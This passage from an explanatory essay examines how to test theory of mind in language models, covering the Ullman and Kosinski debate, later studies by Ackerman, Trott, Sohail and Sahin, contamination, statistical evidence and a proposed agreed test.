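Before Kosinski added those versions, Ullman (2023) had altered two of the stories by hand and tested them on GPT-3.5 in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one version of the first story, the bag was transparent. In the other three, Sam couldn't read, a friend she trusted had told her the bag held popcorn, or she had filled the bag and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave "chocolate" a probability of between 87% and 98% in all four versions. In the story about the cat, Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was after he had moved it to the box. The model gave "basket" a 99% probability.

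The answers also depended on irrelevant details. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36% when the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman first reported the opposite result, then traced the mistake to an extra space in his prompt. If one space can change the most probable answer, a single answer is weak evidence for either side.

Kosinski replied that a few alterations of two stories can't show how often a model fails. He also suggested that GPT-3 might have failed with transparent containers because it didn't grasp transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested such explanations by changing the story in small steps. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This helps explain the failures with transparent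 containers, but not the one in which Sam had written the label herself.

### Answering a question and acting on the answer

Later studies used more models and better controls. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 192 passages to 41 models with public parameters. In each passage, someone moves an object, and its owner either sees this or doesn't. Only 14 of the models reliably changed their predictions depending on what the owner had seen. The best models were right 74.5% of the time. The study left out the leading commercial models, so its results provide little evidence about the chatbots most people use.

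Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, made models act on what they had worked out about a teammate's beliefs. In his text-based game, people put objects into containers, move them, and enter and leave the room. The model then learns that its teammate must name what is in one container. A correct answer earns their team a point. The model can tell the teammate what is there, for a half-point penalty, or do nothing. It should tell a teammate who has missed a change, and do nothing if the teammate's belief is already correct. A model that always does the same thing scores 50%.

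Ackerman tested 28 models, then ran extra controls on those that had shown some success without writing out any reasoning. When they had to act, these models averaged 64.3% on scenarios that contrasted true and false beliefs. When he asked them what the teammate thought was in the container, they were right 99.7% of the time. They also chose the right action 97.4% of the time when he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew and believed. So they could say what the teammate believed, and could choose the right action when given the players' beliefs, but they often failed when they had to do both. Their most common mistake was to tell the teammate something when there was no need.

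The best models were nearly perfect when they reasoned in writing. Their results are good evidence against the restated denial, which allows the model to reason. The same denial would have been correct for many models that answer immediately, which the word "chatbots" also covers.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic paper on it in 1955, which deals with qualities that no single observation defines. For example, nobody can directly observe a person's grasp of false beliefs, so testers have to check whether the scores follow the pattern expected if the test measures it. Benchmarks have the same problem, which Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed in *Measuring what matters* (2025). A benchmark's designers first have to define the ability it measures, because otherwise nobody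 can check whether the scores reflect it.

Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together. Across the 11 models Kosinski tested, scores on the stories about containers correlated at 0.98 with scores on the stories about unseen changes. He took this as a sign that the models used the same ability for both. But larger and newer models are better at most things, so scores on an arithmetic test might have correlated with both sets of scores almost as well.

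Ackerman has more specific evidence. He made some scenarios longer by adding irrelevant events, and others harder by adding changes in what the players knew or believed. Among models that answered without written reasoning, the irrelevant events made little difference, but the extra changes in knowledge and belief lowered the scores of those that had been doing well. We would expect this if the models were keeping track of what the players believed.

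High and low scores can both be misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on several tests. On a test about faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it, Meta's LLaMA2 did better than people and GPT-4 did badly. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 tended to assume that speakers were ignorant, which happened to be the right answer. GPT-4 seemed able to make the inference but was too cautious to commit to a conclusion.

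Success in a game needs similar scrutiny. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, against a computer program that chooses whether to inspect. The program tried to anticipate the player's choices, so a player could gain by anticipating the program's. GPT-5 did about as well as people. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 14.2 points a round, and 22.4 when the researchers made it predict the program's choice first. But its predictions were right less often than chance, so its higher score doesn't show that it had become good at reading its opponent.

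Sohail and colleagues compared the players' choices with several mathematical models of how people play. One model assumes that players learn only which choices pay off, while another assumes that they also consider how the opponent will react. This comparison is better evidence than the earnings alone, although the opponent was a program and had no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

### How much a pass is worth

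A pass is strong evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would rarely pass. Suppose that before the test we give a probability of *p* that a system has the ability. If systems with the ability pass with probability *a*, and systems without it pass with probability *b*, then the probability after a pass is:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The table compares an easy test with a stricter one.

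| | Easy test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with the ability pass | 95% | 85% |
| Systems without it pass | 60% | 10% |
| Probability after a pass, starting from 50% | 61% | 89% |
| Probability after a pass, starting from 10% | 15% | 49% |
| Probability after a failure, starting from 50% | 11% | 14% |

The easy test might consist of ordinary false belief stories, which a system can pass by repeating labels. Passing it is therefore very weak evidence of the ability, but failing it is strong evidence against the ability, because nearly every system with the ability would pass. The strict test might add Kosinski's controls. More systems with the ability would then fail by accident, but a pass would be much stronger evidence.

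The conclusion also depends on how likely the ability seemed before the test. Ullman recommends starting with a strong presumption that models lack it, because people are quick to see minds where there are none. A sceptic who starts at 10% and a neutral observer who starts at 50% can agree about everything in the table and still be 40 percentage points apart after the system passes the strict test. If it then passes another, independent test that is just as strict, their estimates will rise to 89% and 99%.

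The second test has to be of a different kind. If a system has a shortcut that works on every story with a label, passing ten such stories is little better evidence than passing one. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends the approach researchers use with animals and young children, ruling out rival explanations one at a time and combining several kinds of evidence.

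The formula also shows how passing the same test can be stronger evidence of an ability in a child than in a model. Ullman rejects the choice that Kosinski's results seemed to force, between accepting that models have the ability and concluding that the tests psychologists use on children never measured it. A child has come across far less language than a model and hasn't read large numbers of stories about people who look in the wrong place. A child without the ability is therefore less likely to pass, so *b* is lower for children and a pass is stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the bar exam. A law graduate's high score is good evidence of legal understanding partly because it usually comes with other things, such as practical experience, that a model with the same score may lack.

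This is a fair reason to treat children and models differently only if the critic can support a higher value of *b* for models. Nobody knows the exact values, but researchers can estimate *b* by giving the test to programs that follow the shortcuts in the table of strategies. If those programs fail, the critic needs to suggest another way a model could pass without the ability.

### How many trials

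About 300 correct answers in a row rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, as in the earlier example of adding two-digit numbers. After *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*, so 40 correct answers rule out only rates above about 7%. One mistake in 300 trials raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation applies to a single system. The 99.7% score in Ackerman's study comes from six models that together made one mistake in about 300 answers. Each gave about 50 answers, so even a model that made no mistakes could have a failure rate of up to 6%.

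The questions also have to be a random sample of the kind of question the claim is about. Asking about the same bag of popcorn 300 times shows only how reliable the model is with that story. Trott and colleagues' 192 passages are 16 versions of each of 12 stories, so they are good for measuring the effect of small changes but cover only 12 situations. Sohail and colleagues' 2,099 "agents" are repeated runs of models from four families, which show how consistently those models play but not how models from other companies would do.

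### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination is a particular problem with false belief tests because the classic stories are famous. Kosinski's assistant wrote new ones in August 2021, and the models he tested were trained on data from before September of that year. They were therefore unlikely to have seen these stories, but they may well have seen others with the same plot. Kosinski considers some exposure unavoidable and thinks that children also learn about false beliefs partly from stories. The control versions test whether a model can adapt what it has learned when the facts change, which matters more than whether it has seen similar stories.

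*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a further problem, called "training away". A company may update its model to fix published failures. The paper compares this to a program that answers multiplication questions from a table and adds an entry each time it makes a mistake. The program gets more questions right without learning to multiply. Ullman admitted in a footnote to his earlier paper that publishing his alterations had probably made them less useful to future researchers.

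Researchers can address this by writing new questions, keeping them private until the test is over, and using a version of the model that the company can't change in the meantime. Changing the names and objects may not be enough if the plot stays the same. Ackerman's game differed more from published questions, because models had to choose an action under unfamiliar rules. A model that fails a published question can still get better at the skill being tested, but researchers need new questions to show it.

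### A fair comparison with people

Adults don't get every question right, though critics sometimes assume they would. In Trott and colleagues' data, 613 people each completed one passage, and 82.7% of them were right. A model with the same score might look deficient to someone who expected 100%. Hu and colleagues report, from another part of Strachan's research, that people also do worse on altered stories like Ullman's, although the models' scores fell further.

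The model and the people it is compared with also have to be scored the same way. Kosinski gave GPT-4 credit for a task only if it got all 16 answers right, but compared it with children who had mostly been scored more leniently. If adults got each answer right 82.7% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, only about 5% would get all 16 right. The real figure would be higher, because some questions were very easy and mistakes tend to cluster. Still, the stricter scoring probably made GPT-4 look worse relative to children than it was.

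The choice of human participants also matters. Ackerman recruited ten people through online channels about AI alignment and suspected that they were more intelligent and attentive than average. He therefore used their results only to show that the scenarios were clear and that people could do the task. To claim that a model does better or worse than adults in general, researchers would need to test a larger, more typical group, with the same instructions and number of attempts as the model.

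Hu and colleagues warn that difficult tests may require skills unrelated to beliefs, such as remembering a long story or knowing what "transparent" means. Researchers can check for this with control questions. If a model gets the cat's current location wrong, its wrong answer about where John will look is weak evidence of whether it understands John's belief.

### Information that the system does not use

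Some tests examine a model's internal activity, but finding information there doesn't show that the model uses it. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study that found information about true and false beliefs in language models' internal activity. As with the Othello network, researchers have to alter this activity to find out whether the model uses the information.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, did this with two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and its owner later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice sees it move in some versions but not in others. The researchers tested the models' attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They copied each head's output, one head at a time, from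 the model's run on one version into its run on another, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer.

They found two largely separate groups of heads. One group, in the middle layers, signals whether Alice's belief has become out of date. A later group retrieves the answer. In Qwen, the researchers also pushed 22 heads from the first group towards the pattern that goes with the other kind of story, and the model's preference shifted strongly towards the other street. Because any large enough disturbance might change an answer, they compared this shift with the effect of random changes of the same size. They also applied the original changes to the wrong heads, which had almost no effect.

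### Tests that demand human methods

Sahin and colleagues found that much the same heads respond when a story contains no beliefs. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue also goes out of date when the truck moves, and so does a copy of a list in a Python program when someone changes the original. Changes derived from the photograph stories shifted Qwen's answers about beliefs slightly more than changes derived from the belief stories did, and changes derived from the Python programs had 75% as much effect.

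People seem to do this differently. The right temporoparietal junction, a region of the human brain, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to similar stories about outdated photographs. The experiments might have missed other machinery for beliefs in the models, so Sahin and colleagues don't draw the conclusion a critic might draw, that the models don't understand beliefs and only detect that a record is out of date.

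Hu and colleagues distinguish three things people may mean when they say that a model has theory of mind: it gives the same answers as people, it reaches those answers by the same computation, or that computation also works like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. The result for photographs and Python is relevant to the two claims about computation. Using it against the claim about answers would require models to solve the problem as people do, which is a human-centred bias unless the critic can say why the method matters.

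A model's method can matter because nobody can test every situation in which people have false beliefs, and knowing the method helps to predict what the model will do in the untested ones. But a critic who objects to the method should be able to name a situation in which it would go wrong. A system that detects only that some record is out of date might give wrong answers when Alice and Bob have different outdated beliefs about the same truck. Sahin and colleagues suggest cases like this for future research. If the model gets them right, the critic has to find another prediction or accept that the difference in method doesn't affect the ability.

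### The finished test

The parties can now restate the denial as "Given new short stories, this version of the model is much less accurate than adults at predicting what characters with true and false beliefs will say and do."

To test it, someone who belongs to neither side writes 300 pairs of stories that cover many situations. The stories in a pair differ in one fact, such as whether Sam can see through the bag, and this changes the right answer. Half of the pairs ask what a character believes, and the other half ask for an action, as in Ackerman's game. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right. Every story also has a question about what really happened. A typical group of adults answers the same questions under the same conditions. Before anyone sees the results, the parties agree on what they will mean:

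| Result | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| The model scores no more than 5 points below the adults | The critic drops the restated denial |
| The model scores at least 15 points below the adults but does as well on the factual questions | The defender accepts the restated denial |
| The model scores at least 15 points below the adults and also does worse on the factual questions | Neither, because the model may not have followed the stories |
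| The model scores between 5 and 15 points below the adults | Neither, and they report the difference |

With 300 pairs on each side, chance will rarely move the difference by more than about six points. The limits of 5 and 15 points are examples. A company that wanted a model to mediate between angry customers could require a smaller gap, as long as it set that limit before the test.

If the critic concedes, the conclusion is only that this version of the model predicts what people in such stories will say and do about as well as adults do. The critic can still doubt that the model could follow a negotiation in which five people are misleading one another, but that is a separate claim that needs its own test. If the defender concedes, the conclusion is equally narrow, and a later version of the model might do better.

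### What no such test can reach

Some people would accept either result and still deny that the model understands, because they think understanding requires a particular history or conscious experience. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another patient, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. If the system understands Alex but not Alex B., the only reason is that it has talked with Alex and never with Alex B. Records of its conversations could show which patient it had talked with, but no test of its answers or internal activity could.

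No such records exist for conscious experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience might sometimes cause understanding without being part of it. Perhaps nobody can form a good internal model of love without having been in love, but the understanding consists of the model. If so, researchers could look for the model even though they couldn't look for the experience.

If understanding includes the experience itself, this kind of test can't show that a system understands. A system could get all 300 pairs right, and researchers could show that it used the right information, without anyone learning whether it had the experience. Because there is no accepted way to measure experience, neither side can name a result that would change its mind.

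The requirement is also harder to defend for false beliefs than for love or grief. Most people can work out, without feeling anything in particular, that Sam expects chocolate. A critic who thinks experience is necessary even here would have to say which experience people have when they work it out, and what a correct prediction lacks without it.
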